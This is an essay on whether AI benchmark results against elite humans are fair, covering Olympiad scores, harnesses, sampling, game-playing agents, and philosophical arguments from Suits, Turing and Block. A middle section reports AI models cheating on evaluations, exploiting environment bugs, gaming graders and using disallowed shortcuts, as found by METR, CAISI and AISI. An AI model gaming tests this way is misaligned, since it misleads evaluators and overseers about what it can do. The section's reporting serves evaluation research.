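# Are comparisons between AI systems and the best humans fair? The "cheating" objection to scale, swarms and ensembles

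## The objection and the terms it uses

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which was enough for a gold-medal score. Critics objected that the AI systems had in effect competed as teams in a contest for individuals. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl wrote that models often generate several solutions and grade them to find the strongest. She compared this to having several students work separately, then meet and hand in only the best solution. Students allowed to do this would probably score higher too.

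The objection is older than language models. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an American magazine dismissed its play in the first game as brute-force calculation but found brilliance in the second. Twenty years later, a journalist described OpenAI's agents for the team video game Dota 2 as "basically cheating" because they received exact game data that a human player has to click around the screen to find. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) collects these reactions. Researchers have since compared AI scores with those of olympiad medallists, working specialists, crowds of forecasters and whole organisations, and some version of the objection turns up each time.

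### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A driving test is similar because every candidate faces the same kinds of manoeuvre and the examiner marks everyone by the same criteria.

The candidate is harder to identify, because "the AI" can mean several things. The model is the trained network alone. The harness is the software around the model, which determines its tools, its memory between steps and how it submits answers. The system is the model, harness and computing budget together. When an accountant prepares a tax return, her knowledge corresponds to the model, and her office, with its calculator, filing cabinet and online form, corresponds to the harness. The system that produces the return is the accountant in her office, with the hours the client pays for. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers by the AI company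 Anthropic, likewise explains that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a harness and a model working together. These terms are not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the field's vocabulary as blurring faster than people can agree on it. Anthropic uses "scaffold" as another word for the harness, and "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs a test and adds up the marks.

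The distinction can decide a result. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports the model's best scores in two harnesses. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in a plain harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, and 99.9% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", the model scored 96.7% in the second harness. OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the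 oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed those two settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

News readers could easily miss this. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web reported that the two scores in a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, came from different harnesses, and admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

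Inference compute is the computing power a system uses while answering, rather than during training. It is like the hours an accountant spends on one tax return, as opposed to her years of study. Inference compute has grown quickly. The commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as writing that the company's earlier o1 model thought for seconds and the Olympiad model for hours.

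A developer can also use inference compute for parallel sampling, which means running the same task many times independently, as a wedding photographer takes forty frames of the same group. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, or in this example, that everybody has their eyes open in at least one frame. If the photographer picks one frame and delivers only that, she is doing what engineers call best-of-n, which means making n attempts and submitting the one that a selection step prefers. The couple cannot tell from the one print how many frames she took. To choose well, both the photographer and an AI system need some way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Anything that tells right answers from wrong ones is called a verifier, and it may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests or a second model.

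An ensemble combines the answers of several models or runs into one. Three radiologists form an ensemble if they read the same scan without conferring and the hospital follows the majority. In a swarm, many agents divide a task and exchange information while they work, as reporters in a newsroom do on election night. The mathematician Terence Tao, an Olympiad gold medallist, imagined a human version in which all six members of a national Olympiad team work on one problem at once and tell each other about partial progress and dead ends.

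Finally, the human baseline is the human performance with which an AI score is compared. A runner's five-kilometre time may look fast beside the average adult's but slow beside a good club runner's. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took for each level the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This baseline is somewhat stiffer than "the average person", because people who gave up on a level do not count towards its median. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that many claims of "human level" rest on comparisons with whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or the researchers' own collaborators.

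### The objection in four steps

With these terms the complaint about teams becomes an argument that one can check piece by piece.

1. A score shows a capability only if the entrant reached it by the means the test presupposes.
2. The test holds human entrants to one mind, limited time and no help.
3. The AI entrant used many attempts, many copies or far greater resources.
4. So the AI entrant's score does not show that it matched the humans.

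The objection concludes only that the score does not show the system could match the medallists under exam conditions. The system might still be able to, so the conclusion is more modest than the word "cheating" suggests.

Step 1 is common sense in many settings. A pupil who copies out a published translation hands in good French, but the work doesn't show how good his own French is. But "means" can refer to a machine's mechanism or to the conditions it works under, and past complaints have often mixed the two. The magazine's objection to Deep Blue was about mechanism, because the machine searched through positions, whereas a grandmaster supposedly understands them. The objection to the Dota 2 agents was mostly about conditions, since they had information and controls that no human player had. Someone who doesn't care how a machine reasons can still care how many tries it had. The objection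 is strongest when it is about conditions, as it is in Riehl's version.

Step 2 describes the Olympiad accurately. Contestants work with pen and paper in two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and may not talk to one another. But step 2 does not describe the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the human entrants are university teams. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that a Google DeepMind system also reached gold-medal level there and solved a problem that none of the human teams solved. Objecting that the AI entered as a team has little force in that contest, although objecting that it entered as a far larger team might have more.

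The move from step 1 to step 2 also requires the limits on the human entrants to be part of what the test is meant to measure, and not every limit is. The ban on conferring clearly is, since the medal goes to an individual. The limit of four and a half hours may have as much to do with the practicalities of holding an exam for hundreds of teenagers as with any idea of what mathematical ability is.

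Step 3 is a factual claim that outsiders often cannot verify. The president of the Olympiad, for example, said that his organisation could not validate how much computing power the AI entrants had used. It is also unclear what counts as "far greater resources". *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) discusses the criticism that AI systems succeed only with vastly more resources than a brain has. It replies that the comparison is not straightforward, because the brain is thought to have more than 80 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. An AI system seems to use far more energy than a brain, but it may not have more parts. Even where the extra resources are beyond dispute, the objection holds only if they affected the result. If the first of a hundred attempts would have earned the same marks, the other ninety-nine do not support the objection.

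### The reply

Defenders of the scores have a different idea of what a capability is. A highway authority that receives the load calculation for a new bridge wants to know whether the bridge will stand, not whether one engineer did the sums in an afternoon or forty did them over a month, with or without software. The argument behind this example also has four steps.

1. To have a capability is to be able to bring about a certain kind of result.
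2. If the result is right, the way it came about does not change what people can do with it.
3. The extra attempts, copies and computing power belong to the system, and whoever runs the system can use them again.
4. So the score shows what the system can do, whatever limits the human entrants worked under.

Much of the research on measuring AI progress tends to judge systems by what they accomplish, not how. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people across ten mental faculties, takes this approach. It also recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools, since the bare model is often impossible to separate out and nobody deploys it bare. An earlier Google DeepMind framework, "Levels of AGI", likewise defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by capabilities rather than processes.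 *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that this choice was partly practical, because researchers have little insight into the mechanisms of many AI systems, and that the framework allowed that processes might return to the definition if that insight improved.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that systems can surpass people without imitating them, through self-play or large-scale search, and that tying benchmarks to human baselines risks aiming at the wrong target. On that view, the question of fairness hardly arises. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* similarly argues that if OpenAI's Olympiad entry did run many processes at once, AI systems can also do that in the real world, and it is no more unfair than a human brain firing many neurons at the same time.

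The neuron comparison proves too much, because the same reasoning would count a roomful of students as one contestant. Step 3 of the reply is a better argument, and readers can check it by asking whether the system's eventual users will have the computing budget that produced the score. Sometimes they will, but sometimes the score came from a one-off run that no customer could afford.

The bridge example has its own limit. The authority wants the calculation itself, and a second engineer can check it. Olympiad organisers already have the solutions, so an answer is useful only as evidence of what the solver could do with other problems, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the solver reached the answer. Burnell and colleagues seem to share this concern. Although they are indifferent to mechanism, they ask that people and machines take the tests under the same conditions, including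 the same access to outside tools.

### Three claims that rest on one score

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same score to support different claims: that an AI system thinks as well as a person, that it can do a particular job, or that it could have a particular effect in the world. Fairness may require something different for each claim.

The objection best fits the claim about thinking. A score is evidence of reasoning only if the number of attempts, the tools and the hints are controlled, because each could otherwise explain the success. Tao has proposed the phrase "artificial general cleverness" for systems that solve hard problems by partly improvised methods. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes artificial general cleverness as a more honest label*, he doesn't consider such solutions true intelligence because they may come from chance or raw computing power,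 but he thinks they can still succeed at many tasks when strict checks filter out the wrong ones. Controls have limits, and Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial opponent that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI even at 99.9%, because its games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

If the claim is about doing a job, it would be odd to insist on pen and paper. The human worker has a computer, colleagues and a deadline that may be weeks away, so a fair comparison gives both sides what they would have at work and then considers cost and reliability. Canaan and colleagues note that replacing a person with a machine is impractical if the machine costs several times as much to run. An agent with a good score can also be too unreliable. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds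 in 75% of attempts will succeed three times out of three only about 42% of the time. Even a fair contest can reveal little about how well someone would do the work. Riehl quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who recalled arriving at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal and being unable to help any of the research mathematicians there. Burnell and colleagues likewise hold that tests of mental faculties cannot replace trying a system on the actual workflow.

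When a comparison is meant to assess effects in the world, equal conditions can be the wrong standard. Someone who wants one working recipe for a toxin can make a thousand attempts and discard 999 failures, provided they can recognise the success. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models for chemical and biological risk, advises test designers in many cases to imitate the conditions that potential attackers would have. Under the standard, developers who include a human baseline should report how much time the participants had and what they could use, from internet access to biological design tools. It also warns that testers can underestimate people as well as models, and suggests giving human participants extra time, proper tools and cash rewards. Without these, a model may look more dangerous than it is because the people it was measured against performed below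 their ability.

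## When an advantage counts as cheating

People use the word "cheating" for at least four complaints about AI scores. The first is that the system broke a stated rule of the test. The second is that it had an advantage its human opponents lacked, such as a view of the whole playing area. The third, which Riehl made about the Olympiad, is that groups had in effect entered an event for individuals. The fourth, made by critics like the magazine writer who dismissed Deep Blue's brute-force play, is that the machine used the wrong kind of method, even if the rules allowed it.

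Cheating, in the ordinary sense, requires breaking a rule. A student who has had private tutors since the age of six has an advantage over her classmates that may seem unjust, but she doesn't cheat by sitting the exam, as she would if she wrote the answers on her sleeve. Entering as a group is cheating only if the event excludes groups. Four friends can run a relay together, but they would be cheating if they split a marathon between them under one race number. The same is true of method. A student who passes a history exam by memorising model essays he barely understands may disappoint his teacher, but he has broken no rule.

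Cheating is hard to define even in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) starts from the common-sense definition, intentionally breaking the rules to gain a competitive advantage, and finds many difficulties with it. For example, players can violate unwritten conventions, or break a rule to cancel out a referee's mistake that helped the other side. AI adds another difficulty, because it is unclear whether a model intends anything. The organisations that test models have mostly left intention out of their definitions of cheating.

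### When a model breaks the rules of a test

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules in June when METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

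The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those runs. METR usually marks them as failures, which gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos.

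Discarding the disputed runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so it was not a neutral choice. The 11.3-hour estimate may be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might also have completed the task without it. The 270-hour estimate includes credit for work the model did not do. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its best rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

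Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found cheating when they searched the records of the centre's past evaluations. They distinguish "solution contamination", where the model gets information that gives the answer away, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing what the task was for. At least 4.8% of runs on an internal cybersecurity benchmark succeeded by cheating. The lower bounds on two public benchmarks were 0.3% or less. NIST (2025), the centre's parent agency, warns that the problem may grow if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat.

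Grader gaming and solution contamination do different damage. Grader gaming earns a passing score without producing the required result, so even someone who cares only about results should refuse to count it. With solution contamination, the result is real, but because the system had access to an existing solution, we still don't know whether it could have solved the problem itself.

Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the test implements it, in a way that subverts the measurement. The definition doesn't require breaking a stated rule. NIST says it goes by the evaluator's intent and does not try to work out whether the model understood, or should have understood, that a solution was unwelcome. It adds that loopholes also distort comparisons between models, because they penalise models that stick to the spirit of the instructions.

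The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ties the word "cheating" more closely to rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly against the rules, and serves as a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. Every model that AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

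The cases these testers describe don't show that parallel sampling or swarms are cheating. In those cases, the model itself took the shortcut during a run. When a system makes a thousand attempts at a problem, the developer usually chose that number, and the test may have had no rule about it. Hamin and Edelman recommend that each benchmark standardise what agents may use. If a benchmark also fixed the number of attempts, exceeding it would be cheating in the ordinary sense, and much of the present argument would go away.

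### The marathon runner and the courier

A rule against an efficient method makes sense in some activities and would be absurd in others. Suits used this difference to define games in *What Is a Game?* (1967). He argues that in work, a person looks for the most efficient means to a goal. In a game, the rules forbid some of the efficient means, and the players accept this only because the game could not exist otherwise. For example, a ladder would be an efficient way to get over a high jump bar, but the rules forbid it. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits shortened the definition to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

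The book also distinguishes two goals in every game. The "pre-lusory" goal (from the Latin for "play") is a state of affairs that someone could bring about without playing a game, such as a ball lying in a hole or a person standing beyond a finish line. The "lusory" goal is winning, which is possible only within the rules.

A marathon runner who takes a taxi to the finish has reached the pre-lusory goal of crossing the line, but she hasn't run a marathon and so can't have won one. A courier who takes the same taxi ride to deliver a parcel has still delivered it, and the customer may well be pleased that it came early. The only difference is that the marathon's organisers wanted people to cover the distance on foot, while the customer didn't care how the parcel got there.

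On this account, both sides of the Olympiad dispute can be right. The pre-lusory goal is to produce correct proofs of five problems, and the AI systems reached it. Whether they did what a gold medallist does depends on the permitted means, and Riehl has a case on that point. The phrase "gold-medal score" conflates reaching the goal with reaching it by the permitted means.

Many tests differ from both marathons and deliveries because their rules protect a measurement. An optician doesn't want patients to memorise the letter chart, because that would hide how well they see. Reading the chart is not a game by Suits's definition, since players of a game accept its limits for the sake of the game itself. Most AI benchmarks are like the eye test. A limit on tools or attempts is worth having if the score would otherwise stop measuring what people want to know, which is also why NIST's definition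 of cheating refers to measurement. The Olympiad is harder to classify because teenagers enter it to compete, while AI companies use it to measure their models.

Suits also argues that a cheat never really wins, because nobody can win a game without playing it, and nobody can play it without obeying its rules. Many philosophers resist this conclusion. The philosopher David Papineau replied that claims of this sort give philosophy a bad name. Taken literally, the claim seems to imply that a sprinter's false start ends the race. Wolf-Root (2018), in *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game*, defends a milder version, in which a golfer who nudges her ball with her foot is not playing golf at that moment, though she may be playing before and after. Breaking a rule that merely carries a penalty, such as the offside rule in football, doesn't interrupt the game. MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do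 not prohibit cheating in sports*, thinks the idea that cheats cannot win has survived mainly because of Suits's influence.

People and AI can be compared without settling this dispute. The comparison depends only on the weaker claim that a result reached by forbidden means is poor evidence of the skill the rules were protecting.

Giving both sides the same freedom is not enough either. In *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from *The Grasshopper*, Suits describes two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, who break every rule they can get away with. Their last chess match begins normally, but soon one pockets his opponent's queen, the other glues a king to the board, and they end up fighting all night. Neither has an unfair advantage, but they are no longer playing chess. Letting human contestants use computers and colleagues too might make the sides even, but it might also change what the contest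 tests.

### Seven kinds of advantage

Complaints about unequal advantages vary more than complaints about broken rules. Canaan and colleagues sort them into seven dimensions of fairness. In video games, most complaints concern two of these, input and output. Input fairness means that both players receive the same information in the same form. Output fairness means that they can act in the same ways, with the same speed and precision.

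AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, raised both questions. A human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to move a camera to see the rest. The first version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind (2019) described that January, instead received a list of units and their properties directly from the game and could observe the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from every player. It beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. The developers then made it move a camera as people do, and it lost a live match to MaNa. One match is not enough to show that the camera caused the loss.

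The main criticism of AlphaStar was that it could control many units at once with unusual efficiency. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* finds it mostly correct that superior speed and accuracy won the early matches, but warns that the usual measure, actions per minute, does not settle the matter because it leaves out how accurate each click was and whether it came during combat. But in a statement that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, DeepMind credited the victories to better decisions, not to click rate, reaction time or the raw interface.

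DeepMind (2019) nevertheless presented a more restricted version in October, which saw the game through a camera and had stricter limits, worked out with TLO, on how often it could act. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* justifies such limits in a way Suits would have recognised, because the game's designers had human limits in mind and removing those limits "changes the nature of the game". Under the new conditions AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of about 90,000 European players, though according to Rock Paper Shotgun it could not beat the very best. Much of its strength had evidently not depended on its earlier advantages.

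OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system that a journalist called "basically cheating", had direct access to data such as the health of every unit in sight. It could also choose an action and its target without moving a mouse. Its reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory close to a person's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed that the agents interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for humans. The same journalist pointed out that tournaments had disqualified human players for using programmable mice. The complaint about the interface is therefore stronger than most, because the critics were applying a rule that human players already had to follow.

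A contest has experience fairness if both sides have practised for the same amount of time and under the same conditions. The machine does not always have the advantage. Cook warned that agents trained by playing against themselves might fail in situations they had never met. When OpenAI let the public play against a later version for four days, it won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one human team beat it ten times in a row, which suggests it had a weakness that its overall win rate did not show.

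Knowledge fairness concerns information that others have compiled, such as a library of chess openings. Most competitions forbid people to consult one during a match, so an organiser who lets the machine use one has to decide whether the human may too. Compute fairness concerns whether both sides have the same computing power, which is hard even to define for a brain. The authors say a program that tries out future moves before choosing one is like a chess player with a set of spare boards beside her.

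Psychological fairness is about fear, fatigue and joy, which at present affect only the human player. Ke Jie, a leading Go player who lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo, said that such factors were possibly the weakest part of human beings. A programmer could make a machine play worse at tense moments, but that would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player.

On common-sense fairness, people mostly had the advantage when Canaan and colleagues were writing. Anyone who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in an unfamiliar game can guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid. The game-playing programs of the time had no such background. Each side had some advantages when OpenAI's agents beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019. OpenAI had simplified the game for its agents, and some restrictions on the choice of characters still applied in that match.

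### Whether complete fairness is possible

Canaan and colleagues reasonably consider a game unfair when circumstances that should not affect it substantially favour one side. It would be unfair to hand out chess pieces according to how much each player can lift, but nobody thinks weightlifting is unfair to the weak. Each of their seven dimensions is a matter of degree, and a machine can differ from a person along all of them. They conclude that removing every difference would require a flesh-and-blood opponent, with human senses, hands and nerves, a schooling and a lifetime of ordinary experience.

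The obvious compromises fail when taken far enough. One is to give the human player tools that match the machine's. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that it makes little difference to a mind's abilities whether a resource, such as a notebook, is inside or outside the head. If so, the human could bring a copy of the same program and play its moves, and the program would be playing against itself. The other compromise is to forbid the machine any technique that looks like mere calculation. But one can describe everything a program does as following written instructions, so the ban would eventually prevent any machine from showing mastery of anything.

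The demand for a flesh-and-blood opponent is stricter than Canaan and colleagues' own idea of fairness. AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones on the board, but they acknowledge that giving it a camera and a robotic arm would hardly have made the match fairer, since handling stones is not what Go is about. So a contest can be fair while the contestants differ, provided the differences don't matter to the game. The computer scientist Peter Stone and his colleagues take this approach to football between people and robots, where they want rules that preserve "the essence of the game". For instance, a robot should not run much faster than a person can, and robots should communicate only by sounds that people could hear. The flesh-and-blood standard is more reasonable for the claim that Canaan and colleagues were mainly addressing, that a machine which wins a game has human-level intelligence,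 because almost any difference between the players could undermine that inference.

They also warn against dismissing unfair comparisons as worthless. After a machine reaches a milestone, researchers often reduce its advantages, so that later systems need less human expertise, fewer examples or less speed. AlphaStar's second version fits that pattern. An ability that seems unfair in a game may also be what people want elsewhere. Critics of AlphaStar's unit control were concerned with fair competition, but one commentator defended it on the ground that the research was meant to help with complex real-world problems, where a system should make full use of its strengths.

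### Praise for people and complaints about machines

Canaan and colleagues notice that spectators may call a machine unfair for advantages they admire in a human player. In contests between people, the rules regulate bodies and equipment, with weight classes, disability divisions and bans on certain drugs, but generally treat the other dimensions as part of a player's skill. Spectators admire a grandmaster who knows more openings than her opponent, calculates further ahead or stays calmer under pressure.

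This looks like a double standard, especially since sport accepts inborn physical advantages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Marfan syndrome, a condition that can give people long limbs and flexible joints. Both are a clear advantage in swimming, basketball and volleyball, yet no one tries to exclude or regulate athletes who have it. If people may keep unearned advantages, it seems arbitrary to deny them to a machine.

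Critics have two decent answers. One is that games are built for the range of advantages humans have. Suits imagines a homing device that gives a golfer a hole in one every time, and points out that rules that permit too much make a game dull and eventually destroy it. A very tall basketball player still has to play basketball, but an agent that controls every unit on the map at once may no longer have to decide how to divide its attention, which is the problem StarCraft players face.

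The other answer is that the same victory predicts different abilities in a human and a machine. When a woman plays Go at championship level, people rightly assume that she could also manage on a board of a different size. Most game-playing programs of the period could not do so without further training, so an observer who draws different conclusions from the two victories is responding to a real difference between the players. This answer applies only while the machine in question generalises worse, and someone has to test that instead of assuming it.

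A rough way to tell a fair complaint from a double standard is to imagine a human contestant with the same advantage. Nobody would disqualify an Olympiad student for having an excellent memory, so it is inconsistent to call it unfair that a model remembers more mathematics. A student who passed notes to five friends would be disqualified, so Riehl's objection to group entry is fair. The complaint about OpenAI Five's interface is also fair, because tournaments don't allow programmable mice. Computing power is harder to judge this way. A student who thinks twice as fast as everyone else deserves her medal, but no student could do a thousand hours of thinking in one afternoon, so nobody has had to decide whether the rules for human contestants should allow it.

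## Judging by process or by result

Whether a machine's extra computing power should count against it depends on what people want a performance to show. People can judge a performance by process, meaning how someone reached the result, as a maths teacher does when giving marks for working, or by outcome alone, as a passenger does when checking whether the train arrived on time. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since 1950 about which way to judge machines.

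### Turing's game

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator types questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. People usually remember a simpler version, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person.

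Players in Turing's imitation game type their answers so that their bodies and voices don't affect the judgement. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The machine may produce its answers by any method a digital computer can run.

Turing admitted that the imitation game might still favour the human. A man pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might likewise fail to pass as a person while doing something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, and his only answer was that it would not matter if a machine did play the game well. Failing the game therefore shows very little about a machine, although passing counts in its favour.

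One of Turing's sample exchanges illustrates the handicap. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds the answer is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the error, but occasional arithmetic mistakes would help a machine pass for a person.

His game therefore rewards resembling people rather than matching their results. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls systems that resemble people "human-like" and systems that match their results "human-level". Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time, so a system with a perfect score would have been less like them than one that scored 70%. Ying and colleagues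 accept that copying human mistakes may be counterproductive for tasks with a correct answer, such as proving theorems. Most people who defend an AI system's Olympiad score are claiming that the system is human-level, so they don't need the score to show that it is human-like, and it is little evidence of that.

### Block's table of conversations

The best-known argument against judging intelligence by outcome alone is in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block first strengthened the view he meant to attack. Human judges are unreliable because people are easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that picked out key words and returned stock questions, was convincing enough that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block's stronger version therefore drops the judge and defines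 intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He chose "capacity" so that the definition would cover people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid.

Block then described a machine that meets the definition. A very large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

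1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent. In Block's phrase, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
4. So intelligence is not that capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

The argument depends on its third step. Block supports it with a man called Jones, who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black on one board and white on the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, waits for the second grandmaster's reply, and plays that against the first, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Once we know this, we can't judge Jones's chess by his results, because the moves are the grandmasters'. In the same way, if the machine makes a clever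 pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

Block denies that this would make every machine's intelligence belong to its programmers. On his view, if engineers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did much to produce it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than the nature of its internal processes.

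Block's conclusion is also narrower than people sometimes think. He needs only one kind of process to rule out intelligence, and can allow that any number of others produce it. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent.

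Block's argument counts against a system that repeats answers somebody else worked out. It doesn't support disqualifying a system for running many copies or making many attempts, because a model that writes a thousand proofs for a new problem has no list to read them from. Hamin and Edelman found solution contamination, where a model comes across the answer during a test. That is much closer to what Jones does.

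### Could anyone build the table?

The table quickly becomes unmanageably large. Suppose the interrogator can choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, far fewer than in real conversation. The programmers must prepare one reply for every possible history of remarks, which means 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and 1,000ⁿ for the nth. Suppose also that a million writers each produce one reply per second without stopping.

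| Interrogator's remarks | Replies needed for the last turn | Time for a million writers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 7 | 10²¹ | 32 million years |
| 10 | 10³⁰ | over two million times the age of the universe |

Block's own figures are far larger. He starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences and guesses that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, so there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Preparing only one reply to each remark, as in the table above, would reduce this to about 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still far too many to store.

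Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible. His opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is, and a single conceivable exception refutes such an account. If somebody's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. He adds, less persuasively, that the tapes might fit inside a human head in a universe where matter is infinitely divisible. More practically, he suggests that a small table combined with some of Weizenbaum's tricks, perhaps restricted to the 850 words of Basic English, might do as well as most of us, since people get bored, lose track of the conversation and ramble.

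Block's opponents could instead build the impossibility of his machine into the definition of intelligence. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Intelligence might then be defined as the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the definition now mentions how the machine works. He also replies that "averting" is ambiguous. If it means delaying the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine may qualify. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, since our brains may only delay it too.

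The impossibility of the table is therefore no answer to Block's objection to a definition of intelligence. But most people who cite an AI score are treating it as evidence about a machine that exists, not defining intelligence, and for them the count is very useful. If no machine could store all the conversations, one that copes with a long and unpredictable conversation must be doing something other than looking up replies.

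The same count also shows when a score is poor evidence. Block's table is too large to build only because the interrogator can say so many different things. A benchmark with 500 published questions needs a table of only 500 lines, so a version of his machine could easily pass it, or any other fixed exam whose questions had leaked.

### Deep Blue and "brute force"

Critics treated Deep Blue much as Block treated his imaginary machine. In 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. Friedel (2026) recalls in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* that this was the first time a machine had beaten a world champion in standard tournament play. According to Time, Deep Blue's 512 processors reviewed 200 million positions per second. The Washington Examiner calculated that, at an average of three minutes a move, this came to 36 billion possible outcomes for each decision.

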